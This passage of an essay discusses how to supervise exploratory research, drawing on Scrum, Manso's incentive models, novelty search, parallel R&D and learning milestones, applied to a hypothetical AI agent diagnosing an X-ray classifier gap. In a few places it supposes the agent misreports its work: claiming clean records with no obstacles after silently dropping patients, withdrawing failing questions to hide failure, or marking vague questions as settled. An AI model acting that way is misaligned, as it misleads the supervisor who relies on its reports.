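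The group also tried to copy the meetings that Scrum teams hold between sprints. Every student gave a 15-minute presentation on progress, results and plans about once a month. Hicks and Foster dropped this after a couple of months, concluding that students had to report results too early, which made the talks dull for everyone else. Students then gave talks only when they had something to present. So the frequent status reports transferred well to research, but the scheduled presentation of results, the closest equivalent to showing working software, did not.

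After about 18 months, the professors surveyed all 13 students in their group. Eight of them remembered the old system, and none rated the new one worse on any question. Relations with fellow students improved most, by a median of 2.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 for relations with their own adviser. This evidence is thin because the professors surveyed their own students, the students rated the old system from memory, and there was no comparison group. The students also rated the quality of their own research, so the survey shows that they liked the system and felt more productive, but it gives little evidence of whether the research improved.

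One student's complaint is more informative here than the averages. Under the old system, he could spend a day or two a week on vague ideas that might lead to a future project. With three meetings a week, he felt he had to show constant progress on his current one. His supervisors had said that students could report exploration, but he thought only senior students would dare to do so.

The other study, Senabre Hidalgo's *Adapting the scrum framework for agile project management in science* (2019), covers a British centre for policy evaluation with more than 50 members in 14 organisations. Senabre Hidalgo interviewed 17 researchers and observed the centre for six months, during which he ran an agile process for one of its projects. He concluded that research teams need to adapt the methods very flexibly and learn by doing. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single centre, was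 gathered by an observer who took part, and consists mostly of what researchers thought of the methods.

Short status reports save a supervisor time, but they reveal only the problems that their author recognises or happens to mention. In the Maryland arrangement, each professor spent about 45 minutes a week on status meetings for the whole group, and saved longer discussions for students who needed them. The specialist could supervise her agent in a similar way, asking for a few lines every few hours and reading further only when something looked wrong. However, a student who is stuck usually knows it, whereas the agent that dropped every patient without a follow-up visit would have reported that it had cleaned the records and had no obstacles.

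## The case for leaving researchers free and judging results at the end

Hicks and Foster's student gave up a day or two a week of vague exploration because he felt he had to show progress at every meeting, even though his supervisors had told him he didn't have to. Some writers on science and innovation think any regular measure of progress tends to do this kind of damage. They would choose good researchers, give them time and judge their results at the end.

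### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for scientific freedom in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, few of those pieces will fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to every new piece the others place. A central director would limit the whole group to one person's ideas. Scientists coordinate similarly, by reading one another's published results.

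Polanyi also thought that nobody can steer research towards a practical end, because its steps are unpredictable. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

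He still wanted scientists to be judged, and thought referees should reject weak papers and universities should appoint the best people they could attract. He praised Manchester for appointing four eminent physicists in a row to its chair of physics, each from a different specialism, whereas a committee might have asked which specialism the country lacked.

Polanyi's argument is narrower than its tone suggests. He excluded research that companies and governments run for their own purposes, which would include the hospital task. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would moderate his main conclusions. The puzzle gives a reason to avoid central direction but not to avoid observation, since the helpers succeed only because everyone can see each piece as it goes in.

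### Why ordinary pay favours the known method

The economist Gustavo Manso formally modeled the case for patience in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). A funder hires a researcher for two rounds of work. In each round, the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or do nothing, and the round ends in success or failure. The funder sees the results but not the researcher's choices.

At first, the new method is less likely to succeed than the known method, but one success is enough to make it look better. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has an even chance of suiting the problem. If it does, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if not, it never succeeds. Its chance of success in the first round is therefore 40%. A success would show that it suits the problem, which would raise its chance in the second round to 80%.

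A researcher who sticks to the known method will average 1.00 successes over the two rounds. If the researcher instead tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one, the average is 0.40 + (0.40 × 0.80) + (0.60 × 0.50) = 1.02. The difference is small, but Manso points out that it grows when the researcher has more rounds to use what they learned, or when colleagues can use it too.

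Suppose a round takes $1,000 worth of effort with the known method and $1,200 with the new one, and the researcher always fails if she does nothing. On average, trying the new method takes $280 more in effort and yields 0.02 more successes. Under ordinary pay for performance, with a fixed sum for each success, she will try it only if that sum is at least $14,000. The funder would then pay $14,280 on average for effort worth $2,280.

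Manso's formulas give a much cheaper contract, shown in the table. It pays nothing if only the first round succeeds, $2,000 if only the second does, and $5,250 if both do. It costs the funder $2,280 on average.

| Results in the two rounds | Fixed sum per success | Manso's contract | Manso's contract for a longer shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | $28,000 | $5,250 | $7,333 |
| Success, failure | $14,000 | $0 | $0 |
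| Failure, success | $14,000 | $2,000 | $2,667 |
| Failure, failure | $0 | $0 | $667 |

The contract works because each result is evidence of which method the researcher used. A first-round success is more likely with the known method (50% against 40%), so a bonus for it rewards researchers for sticking with that method. Two successes in a row are more likely with the new method (32% against 25%), so the funder does better to hold the money back until the second result is in. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, though each has one success.

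The last column shows when a funder should pay for failure. Suppose the new method suits the problem only three times in eight, which gives it a 30% chance of success in the first round. Two successes are then slightly less likely with the new method than with the known one, and an early failure is the better sign that the researcher tried the new method. The best contract pays her $667 for an early failure, and she keeps the money even if she fails again. This gamble loses a little on average over two rounds, so it makes sense only for a funder who can keep using the method afterwards.

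### Firing, short contracts and feedback

The threat of dismissal, like a bonus for early success, pushes researchers toward the known method. Suppose the funder goes back to a fixed sum per success but dismisses anyone who fails in the first round. A researcher using the known method can now expect 0.75 successes, and one who tries the new method only 0.72. The new method no longer comes out ahead because a researcher whose experiment fails is dismissed before they can return to the known method.

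This effect can occur without a nervous employee. If the specialist started many agent runs and shut down every one that had no success on the first day, the runs that tried something new would do worse on average, even though they would have done better if left alone.

Manso still sees a use for dismissal, since it also deters people from doing nothing. If people are mainly tempted to be idle, a funder may do well to threaten dismissal more often than seems fair. But if they are mainly tempted to play safe, the funder may do better to promise to keep them on, even when letting them go would save money. He gives academic tenure as an example of such a promise.

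Such promises have to cover the whole period, because the researcher needs to know in the first round what a success in the second will be worth. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for the known method, but always costs more for the new one. If the new method is hard enough for the researcher, no series of short contracts will persuade her to try it.

However, Manso's model does not support leaving researchers alone until the end. In one version, only the funder can judge the first round's result, so the funder has to tell the researcher whether to keep the new method or drop it. Manso calls timely feedback essential to exploration, but he attaches no punishment to it. The specialist would therefore read the agent's work on the first evening and say that the contrast correction had failed, without counting the failure against the run.

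### Patience and waste

A funder may reply that a patient researcher and an idle one look the same for a long time. Manso's contracts pay mostly for successes to discourage idleness. But the funder in his model knows the odds of success for both methods and how much effort each takes, and everybody can see at the end of the second round whether the work succeeded. People who fund exploratory work can usually only guess at the odds, and the work may have no obvious end point at which to judge the results and make the final payment.

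Funders also have a reason to stop projects too soon. *Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022) models a team working on a project with two milestones that may turn out to be impossible. As the team works without success, its members privately lose confidence, and the funder has to pay them more to keep them from putting off the work or waiting for a colleague to make the discovery. To reduce those payments, the funder ends the project earlier than would be best for the funder and team together. Because a promise of patience is expensive to keep, researchers may reasonably doubt it.

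Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the team's experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

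The specialist is in a better position than most of these funders. The agent has no salary to protect, and if it keeps a complete log, she can see which methods it tried. Manso notes that a funder with even a rough indication of what the researcher did should base part of the pay on that. When a day's test fails, the specialist can judge whether it was a sensible one to run, which is much harder for someone who sees only results.

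Manso cites field studies and a laboratory experiment in support of parts of his theory, but the model alone shows only what follows from its assumptions. One assumption is that everyone can recognise a first-round success from the result, but in exploratory work the measure of success may be misleading.

### When progress points the wrong way

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley study this problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They work in evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly generates many candidate solutions, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best ones. The score normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a score often leads the search into a dead end, because the steps that lead to a difficult goal may look nothing like it. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens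 when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like moving away from the goal.

They tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and the program bred the networks. The ordinary search rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. It used the exit only to decide when to stop. As a control, a third version chose robots at random.

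Both mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit. In the hard maze, a robot had to move much further away from the exit before it could get there. Each search could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty search | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

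On the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked every time but took three times as many trials, an average of about 56,000 compared with 18,000. On the hard maze, it did no better than chance because the robots got stuck in the dead ends nearest the exit.

The hospital task has a similar dead end. If the specialist judged the agent by accuracy at the new hospital, the contrast correction would count as progress because it raised accuracy from 81% to 81.5%, but tracing the errors to bedridden patients would not, because it doesn't change accuracy. An agent trying to raise its score would therefore keep adjusting contrast.

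Lehman and Stanley also consider the obvious remedy, a series of easier goals leading up to the hard one, much like a list of milestones. Other researchers have trained programs successfully this way. But someone has to know the right steps beforehand, and for an ambitious goal that may be impossible.

### Whether mazes are like research

The bottom row of the table is the best reason for caution. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always find a new place to finish by wandering off into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, not significantly better than the 2 for ordinary search. Much of its earlier success had depended on the walls, which limited the ways to be new, so that a robot soon had to learn to get round corners.

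The available data and equipment limit what research can do, but they still leave many possible directions. An agent told to find something new in the X-rays could report hundreds of patterns that nobody had noticed because they don't matter. The specialist would have to set further limits, for instance by asking only for differences between the two hospitals that could affect a diagnosis.

Two other features of the maze experiments are rare in research. Each trial took so little computation that novelty search could use an average of 35,000 to solve the hard maze. And although the search ignored the exit, the program could immediately detect when a robot reached it. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is no panacea. Their experiments show that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be worthless, and that nobody may notice until someone tries a search without it. They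 are much weaker evidence that supervisors should give no direction at all.

### Several attempts at once

If nobody can tell early which line of work will succeed, a funder can start several and choose later. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation studied this approach for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959, an early version of his 1961 article) found that parallel work makes most sense when the technical advance is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

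Nelson wanted the parallel work done in the early, cheap stages, where it reduces uncertainty fastest. The Air Force would then drop the weaker designs, so his plan does not leave all judgment to the end. RAND's summary of the study adds that it may sometimes be worth developing several systems completely, testing them all, and giving the production contract to the best. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that a funder should back more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. Combining parallel and sequential work earns more than either alone, though sometimes only slightly.

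Making several attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt at the hospital task independently has a 0.2 chance of finding the true explanation, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.67. With ten attempts, it rises to 0.89. The specialist doesn't have to guess at the start which approach will work, and no attempt has to stop because it began badly.

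But she also has five reports to judge. If each takes her four hours, that is 20 hours from the person whose time is scarcest on the project, and the computer time may cost less than hers. Each extra attempt also adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The second adds 0.16, the fifth 0.08 and the tenth less than 0.03, but each takes her the same four hours to judge.

Even after reading all the reports, she may pick the wrong one. Suppose she always recognises a correct explanation as plausible, but 30% of the wrong ones also convince her. Of five reports, on average one will be right and 1.2 will be wrong but convincing. If she picks at random among those that convince her, she gets the right explanation 43% of the time, not 67%. More runs hardly help, because on average only 45% of the convincing reports are right, however many she collects.

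Independence is also doubtful when one AI model makes all the attempts. Every run may drop the patients without follow-up visits, for example. Suppose a shared mistake like this ruins all five runs half the time, and otherwise each run has a 0.4 chance of success. Each run still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.46, compared with 0.67 if the runs were independent. The specialist could raise that chance by giving the runs different starting points, such as the scanners for one, the patients for another and the labels for a third.

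### Choosing later or changing course

Parallel attempts still assume that the attempts together cover the right possibilities and that the final comparison uses the right test. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, examine what happens when those assumptions fail. They compare selectionism, which means running independent attempts and picking the best one, with trial-and-error learning, in which a single team changes its actions and even its targets as new information appears. By unforeseeable uncertainty, they mean that some of the factors that decide the outcome are ones nobody thought of at the start.

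A simulation compared making parallel attempts with learning by trial and error. It modeled a project as a search over a rugged landscape, where each point is a possible design and its height is the payoff. Without unforeseen factors, a more complex project justified more parallel attempts. With unforeseen factors, the best number of attempts could fall as complexity rose, because each trial revealed less about how the design would really perform. If the team also couldn't test its work in realistic conditions, trial-and-error learning did better.

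The hospital task fits that last case, and the unforeseen factor is the disagreement over labels. If five runs are judged on accuracy at the new hospital, they will be scored against labels that are in question, so the winner may just be the run that best copies the new hospital's labeling habits. A run in which the agent notices the disagreement and asks the specialist what she wants to know would be more useful than the other four.

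A simulation can't show how common such cases are. *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, by Sommer, Loch and Dong, tested the predictions on 58 new companies in Shanghai and found that the better strategy depended on the combination of uncertainty and complexity. Nelson's conditions favour parallel work when people know the target but disagree about the route. When the target may change, someone has to learn from an attempt before it is over, and only the specialist can say whether a new target is the one the company wants.

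## The case for milestones that settle questions

To learn from her agent's work before it ends, the specialist has to know what to look for. She can't list the results in advance, but she can usually say what she is least sure about. Some software engineers and business scholars plan uncertain projects on that basis.

A researcher meets a learning milestone by finding out whether something is true. An ordinary milestone might be "The classifier reaches 90% at the new hospital", while a learning milestone might be "We know whether picture quality explains the gap". A clear "no" meets the learning milestone as fully as a "yes", so the researcher misses it only by failing to find out.

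Yin plans start-up research on two timescales for a similar reason. The final goal remains a bet, and the team gives it a budget without promising a route. For the next problem, the team sets out a precise definition, the evidence so far and a fixed period of work, then plans again when that period ends. Fischman (2008), in *Improving outcomes on experimental projects*, suggests that managers who cannot say how complete a task is should report the questions answered or the risks resolved.

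### Boehm's spiral

Barry Boehm, then chief scientist of TRW's defence division, described the spiral model in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988). He thought many software projects had failed because teams did things in the wrong order. They wrote long specifications for screens that nobody yet understood, then produced large amounts of unusable code. He wanted teams to choose what to do next based on the biggest remaining risk.

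Every round of the spiral follows the same steps. The team writes down its objectives, the alternative ways of meeting them and the constraints, such as cost. Comparing the alternatives usually reveals something important that the team doesn't know, so the team looks for a cheap way to find out, such as a prototype, a survey or a simulation. The answer determines the next step. If the main danger is that users will dislike the product, the team builds a better prototype. If the main danger is a budget overrun, it may switch to an ordinary phased plan. At the end of the round, the main people involved review the results and decide whether to commit to the next one.

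TRW used the method to build a set of tools for its own programmers. The first three rounds went as follows.

| Round | Effort | Objective | Some of what the round settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 person-months | Raise productivity significantly at reasonable cost | Large gains were feasible, but one shared central computer would break security rules |
| 1 | 12 person-months | Double productivity in five years for $10,000 a person | Private offices and personal terminals, with the choice of operating system put off |
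| 2 | 15 people for a year (planned) | Easy-to-use tools for all staff and all phases | Unix as the main operating system, and tools for the early phases first |

TRW spent little before it had learned much. Round 0 could have ended with a decision to write no software, because the team was also considering better training, staffing and offices. The team made its objective more precise as it learned what was possible.

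The team also returned to an earlier stage without treating it as failure. While designing an electronic folder for each programmer's work, it noticed that it could reuse parts of another tool. This exposed gaps in the folder's requirements, so the team rewrote them and ended up with a cheaper, more capable tool.

Boehm reports that every project that fully used the system raised its productivity by at least 50%, and that most doubled it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because he was describing his own company's work and comparing it with a cost model's predictions. The team also misjudged one risk. Many projects writing software for other operating systems refused to work on Unix, so fewer people used the tools than TRW expected.

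His main worry about the method is that it relies on people who can recognise a risk. An inexperienced team may work out the easy parts in great detail and leave the hard parts vague, which gives an "illusion of progress" while the project heads for disaster. Demanding the same detail everywhere doesn't solve this, because scarce experts then have to search for the critical issues. The specialist should therefore ask her agent for the most detail where a mistake would do the most damage, and be suspicious of a report that covers file formats thoroughly but only briefly describes who labelled the images.

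Boehm also admitted in 1988 that the model's milestones were not yet defined in detail. Boehm (2000) describes "anchor point milestones" as a relatively recent addition, so even a method built around changing plans eventually added some fixed points.

### Planning around assumptions

Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan developed a similar method for new businesses, called discovery-driven planning, and introduced it in the Harvard Business Review in 1995. McGrath (2015) recalls in her *July 2015 Newsletter* that the article discussed Euro Disney's bad start and worked through the Japanese soap maker Kao's move into floppy disks.

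*Discovery Driven Planning*, from McGrath's newsletter Thought Sparks, criticizes conventional planning for judging a plan by how close the outcome comes to the forecast. It argues that this makes no sense when the forecasters knew very little, because people then struggle to make a flawed plan come true. It recommends trying to learn as much as possible for as little money as possible.

IdeaScale's *Discovering Perfectly Predictable Mistakes Before You Make Them*, also by McGrath, applies the method to a writer who wants to live on a paid newsletter. The writer starts from a worthwhile result, a profit of $100,000 a year, and works backwards. Fees take almost 16% of a $10 monthly subscription, so the writer must sell about $119,000 of subscriptions a year, which requires 992 subscribers. If one visitor in five subscribes, the newsletter needs about 5,000 visitors.

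The writer lists the assumptions behind these figures and sets checkpoints to test them. The writer first publishes a free version to see whether anyone wants to read about the topic. After three months, the writer starts charging and counts how many free readers pay. If 2% pay instead of 20%, the newsletter needs about 50,000 readers, and the writer has to revise the plan or give it up. The writer has lost only a few months' work, having not yet left a job.

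*Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, 2008) reduces the method to defining the main uncertainties, ranking them and building the milestones on them. The company releases money as the project passes each milestone. McGrath describes this as risking $200,000 to find out whether a $20 million opportunity exists. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, MacMillan adds that a company should plan its exit before it starts, and should not start if leaving would badly hurt its customers or employees.

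Writing assumptions down matters because people forget them. McGrath cites Russell Ackoff's finding that an average company forgot half of the assumptions behind an important decision within about six weeks. An AI agent can keep a perfect list, but it has to recognise an assumption before it can write it down. The hospital agent that dropped every patient without a follow-up visit assumed that those patients were like the rest. If it had written that down, the specialist would probably have spotted the mistake in seconds.

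The evidence for discovery-driven planning is mostly the experience of people who teach it. McGrath keeps a "flops file" of ventures that each lost their parent company at least $50 million, and she blames conventional planning for many of them. But a file of failures cannot show how often conventional plans succeed or how often discovery-driven plans fail. The argument for discovery-driven planning therefore depends on its logic, part of which is simple enough to calculate.

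### Which question to settle first

Suppose a project needs all three of its parts to work. The team tries one part at a time and stops at the first failure.

| Part | Cost to try | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Cost ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

If the team tries A, then B, then C, it always spends 10 units on A. It spends 4 on B only if A works, and 2 on C only if both work, so it spends an average of 10 + (0.9 × 4) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 2) = 14.5 units. In the order B, C, A, it spends an average of 4 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 10) = 9 units, which is 38% less. The project succeeds 36% of the time in either order.

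The cheapest order starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. For any two neighbouring parts, X and Y, trying X first saves the cost of Y whenever X fails, so the average saving is X's chance of failure times Y's cost. Trying Y first saves, on average, Y's chance of failure times X's cost. The first saving is larger when X has the lower ratio, so X should go first in that case. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change the average cost of anything before or after them, so the team can keep swapping until no swap helps.

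Manufacturers have the same problem when an item must pass several inspections. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar say it is already known how to find the least-cost order when the inspections can be done in any order. Experiments often can't be done in any order, because one may need the output of another.

The chances of failure will be guesses, but the best order can stay the same even when the guesses are poor. If the figures for B and C are right, A belongs last however likely it is to fail, because its cost is so high. B and C are close enough that a poor guess could put them in the wrong order, but swapping them raises the average only from 9 to 9.2.

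The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applies this reasoning to his own work in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to start with the easy parts of a project, then reach a hard part that ruined the plan and made the earlier work useless. The hardest part shouldn't always come first, though. He compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy one first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the easy one should go first.

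That assumes a failure shows only when a task is finished. If it can show at any moment, with a constant chance per minute, the hard task is the slightly better choice, because the four-hour job will usually fail well before the four hours are up. A supervisor can therefore ask for early signs of failure. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples and looking at them before preparing a whole dataset. He says he made little progress for over a year before working this way, then finished a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too.

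### The hospital task as four questions

On the first morning, the specialist knows little beyond the 11-point gap between the two hospitals, but that is enough to write four learning milestones. Each has a stopping criterion, which is a result chosen in advance that would end a line of work.

| Question | How the agent settles it | Stopping criterion | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the gap real? | Reproduce both scores, account for every patient, and compare 50 exported images with the originals | If the gap shrinks below 3 points, stop and report a data fault | 3 hours |
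| 2. Do the errors gather in one group of images? | Search half of the new hospital's images by scanner, ward, age and doctor, then check any group on the other half | If no group has at least twice the error rate of the rest, stop searching for groups | 5 hours |
| 3. Does picture quality explain that group's errors? | Apply a correction, after showing that it works on images damaged on purpose | If it recovers less than 2 of the 11 points, drop it | 4 hours |
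| 4. Would retraining on the new hospital's images close the gap? | Retrain on half of them and test on the other half | If it recovers less than 5 points, drop it | 12 hours |

The first question comes first because it takes little effort to answer and a "no" would end the project. The third has to follow the second, regardless of the ordering rule, because the agent needs a group to examine. The agent gets credit under the second question for finding the cluster around the portable scanner, though nobody knew on the first morning that a portable scanner was involved, because the question specifies only the kind of answer needed.

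The specialist sets each threshold by asking what she would do with the result. A repair that recovers less than 2 points of an 11-point gap would not be worth installing. A gain that small might also be luck, since an accuracy score measured on 4,000 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points. An agent also isn't allowed to drop a line of work before reaching one of the criteria, although some agents may do so anyway. If time runs out first, the decision goes back to the specialist, as it does with a spike.

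The research log then records the following entries.

| Time | Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, hour 3 | 1 | Both scores reproduced, every patient accounted for, exported images match | Settled: the gap is real |
| Day 1, hour 8 | 2 | The portable scanner took 1,000 of the 4,000 images but accounts for 400 of the 760 errors | Settled: yes |
| Day 1, hour 12 | 3 | The contrast correction repaired dulled images but raised accuracy at the new hospital only from 81% to 81.5% | Settled: no |
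| Day 3 | 4 | While sorting images for retraining, the agent found that the portable scanner's patients are bedridden, and that the new hospital's doctors label their faint shadows as pneumonia where the old hospital's did not | Withdrawn, with the specialist's agreement |
| Day 3 | New 4 | Do doctors from the two hospitals give the same answer on the same 60 images? | Open |

On day 3, the agent changed direction. It has not retrained the classifier, so a plan with fixed deliverables would show a missed target. The log instead records that a question was no longer worth asking, and the finding that showed why. The retrained classifier would probably have passed its test, because it would have learned the new hospital's labelling habits whether or not they were right.

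An agent could also use a pivot to hide a failure, by withdrawing any question that was going badly. To guard against this, the log keeps the old question, the time spent on it and the reason for the change, and the specialist has to agree to the change, which she can do in a few minutes.

### When one dead end does not end the project

The ordering rule applies when a single failure ends the project, but in much research the parts are alternatives and one success is enough. Suppose A, B and C, with the same figures as before, are three ways of solving one problem. The team stops at the first success, so it should try them in order of cost divided by the chance of *success*, lowest first. That order is C, B, A, with an average cost of 2 + (0.2 × 4) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 10) = 3.8 units. The old order of B, C, A would cost an average of 6.

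The hospital's possible causes are alternatives of this kind. If contrast is not the cause, the labels or the patients may be. Before the specialist decides what comes first, she needs to know whether a "no" would end the project or just rule out one cause.

Allowing second attempts can also change the order. Suppose again that all three parts must work, but if B fails the team can try another method, also at a cost of 4 and with an even chance. B as a whole then costs 6 on average and fails only a quarter of the time, so its ratio of cost to chance of failure is 24. C should now go first, because the project then costs 12.8 units on average, compared with 13.5 if B goes first. Kumar and colleagues extend the inspection problem to allow for rework.

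Researchers can also find it hard to say what a failed attempt has ruled out. Steinhardt warns that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only a thousandth of the possible versions of X. He prefers to ask why an attempt failed, because several approaches may share one fault. He once spent months on attempts that were all failing for the same reason. He also thinks that losing enthusiasm after a few failures doesn't rule out an idea.

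The hospital log has this weakness. The agent showed that one contrast correction did not help, but portable scans can also be blurred or taken from a different angle. A better test would compare images from patients who were X-rayed on both kinds of scanner within a day. If the classifier makes the same mistakes on both images, picture quality is probably not the cause, and the agent can drop all the repairs of that kind at once.

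Repeated failures may also mean that the goal is wrong. Yin treats one failed round as information for planning the next, and several rounds that fail in similar ways as a reason to reconsider the long-term goal. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge how many failures are enough and how similar they must be.

### Uncertainties that nobody listed

Learning milestones need a list of things to find out, so they are vulnerable to the unforeseen factors that Sommer and Loch simulated. In a 2002 article, Arnoud De Meyer, Christoph Loch and Michael Pich contrasted unforeseen factors with foreseen uncertainty, where a team can name the events that might disturb its project and prepare for them. When a team cannot name them, calculating what order to work in doesn't help, because the most important item is missing from the table.

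This seems to be common in practice. In *Project Management Strategies to Maximize Performance in Exploratory Research*, Sullivan and Lines (2012) describe a project in which three universities and several construction and engineering firms developed two ways of storing heat for solar power plants. While building and testing the prototypes, the team recorded 17 unforeseen problems, 14 of them in construction, operation or maintenance and only three in design performance. It also recorded a preferred solution for each, which Sullivan and Lines regard as some of the most valuable knowledge the project produced.

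A log records such surprises only after they happen. Some questions can reveal them earlier because they don't depend on suspecting a particular problem. Steinhardt recommends measuring a ceiling, the best result that anyone could hope for. The specialist could ask a second doctor to read 100 of the new hospital's images and count how often that doctor agrees with the recorded label. If the doctor agrees with only 83 of the labels, a classifier that scores 81% is already doing about as well as a doctor, and the labels need attention. This check might have exposed the real problem on the first day, before anyone suspected it.

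It takes a doctor's time, though, and finds only surprises that affect the labels. The four questions also depend heavily on the specialist's experience. Someone who had never seen a portable scanner might not have thought to sort the errors by scanner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Implementing a Learning Plan to Counter Project Uncertainty* recommends a learning plan even when a project's objectives are unclear. In that case, the plan should be short, and the specialist should expect to replace most of it.

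### Questions that anyone can declare settled

"Is picture quality a problem?" is too vague to be a good milestone. The contrast correction raised accuracy by half a point, so the agent could truthfully answer that quality contributes to the gap and mark the question as settled. If the question had set a threshold of 2 points, the same result would have meant "no". An agent that easily writes plausible conclusions can mark many vague questions as settled, so a supervisor who counts answered questions, as Fischman suggests, would overestimate its progress.

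The solar project had this problem with people. Sullivan and Lines report that the team often claimed to have achieved the desired results even when its work was late or performed worse than expected. They argue that a team will blame every shortfall on unavoidable setbacks unless it defines success precisely.

They also found that nine of the 12 main items due in the design phase were late, and they attributed one delay to the technology and eight to poor execution. One prototype was ready for testing eight months late, and the team placed 64.6% of its equipment orders after construction should have finished. About four-fifths of those orders were for equipment that the original design required. The schedule had changed so often that the team came to treat delay as a normal part of exploratory work, and it set optimistic deadlines because it expected them to move.

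Sullivan and Lines report on one unfinished project, with nothing to compare it with. They helped manage it and decided for themselves which delays were excusable, and managers may be quick to see poor execution where researchers see a hard problem. But the figures on equipment orders depend little on such judgements, and most of the late design items were paperwork, such as reports and cost estimates, that needed no discovery.

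Exploratory projects include a lot of ordinary work that can have ordinary deadlines. Sullivan and Lines recommend planning the basic prototype in full and keeping the flexibility for what the team learns from testing it. In the hospital task, the agent could find that the gap is real or that it isn't, but accounting for every patient involves no such uncertainty. If the agent has not done that by the third hour, it has missed a deadline, and the specialist should ask why.

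## Whether scheduled review makes researchers play safe

The specialist risks little by asking why routine work is late. Asking to see exploratory work may do more harm, because a researcher who knows that someone will judge the results on Friday may choose work that will look good by then. Hicks and Foster's student seems to have done this, though his supervisors had not threatened him.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. Capecchi got his grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third project. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant began their review, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."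 He shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to introduce a study of how funding affects scientists' choices. The story also includes two kinds of review. An advisory review gives the researcher an opinion, which they may ignore. A terminating review can end the work or the money, as every gate can. The reviewers' advice on the third project was wrong but did no harm, because Capecchi could ignore it. The 1984 renewal was a terminating review, and he later wrote that his funding would have stopped abruptly without good results by then. The story is weak evidence about either kind of review, because scientists who ignored good advice and failed rarely get to tell their stories.

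### A lemonade stand with a threat attached

The cleanest evidence on the threat comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), volunteers ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, a player chose the location, price, colour, sugar and lemon from about six million possible combinations, then saw the profit and a customer's comment. Everyone had a letter from the previous manager, who recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district and admitted that he had never tried another location. The best plan was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school, but a player who moved there had to change at least two other choices a lot to match the manager's profits.

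Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to five pay schemes. The table shows how often players tried other locations in the first half of the game, and roughly how many of those who reached the last round were at the school in that round.

| Pay scheme | Players | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | At the school in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profit from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
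| Half the profit from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Rounds 11–20 only, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a small payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Paying players only for late results, rather than for every round, doubled the share who found the best location. The threat of ending the game early removed nearly all of that gain. Only 13 of the 71 players under the plain threat missed the profit target, but the threat affected far more of them. Players in the group said afterwards that it had forced them to concentrate on the business district.

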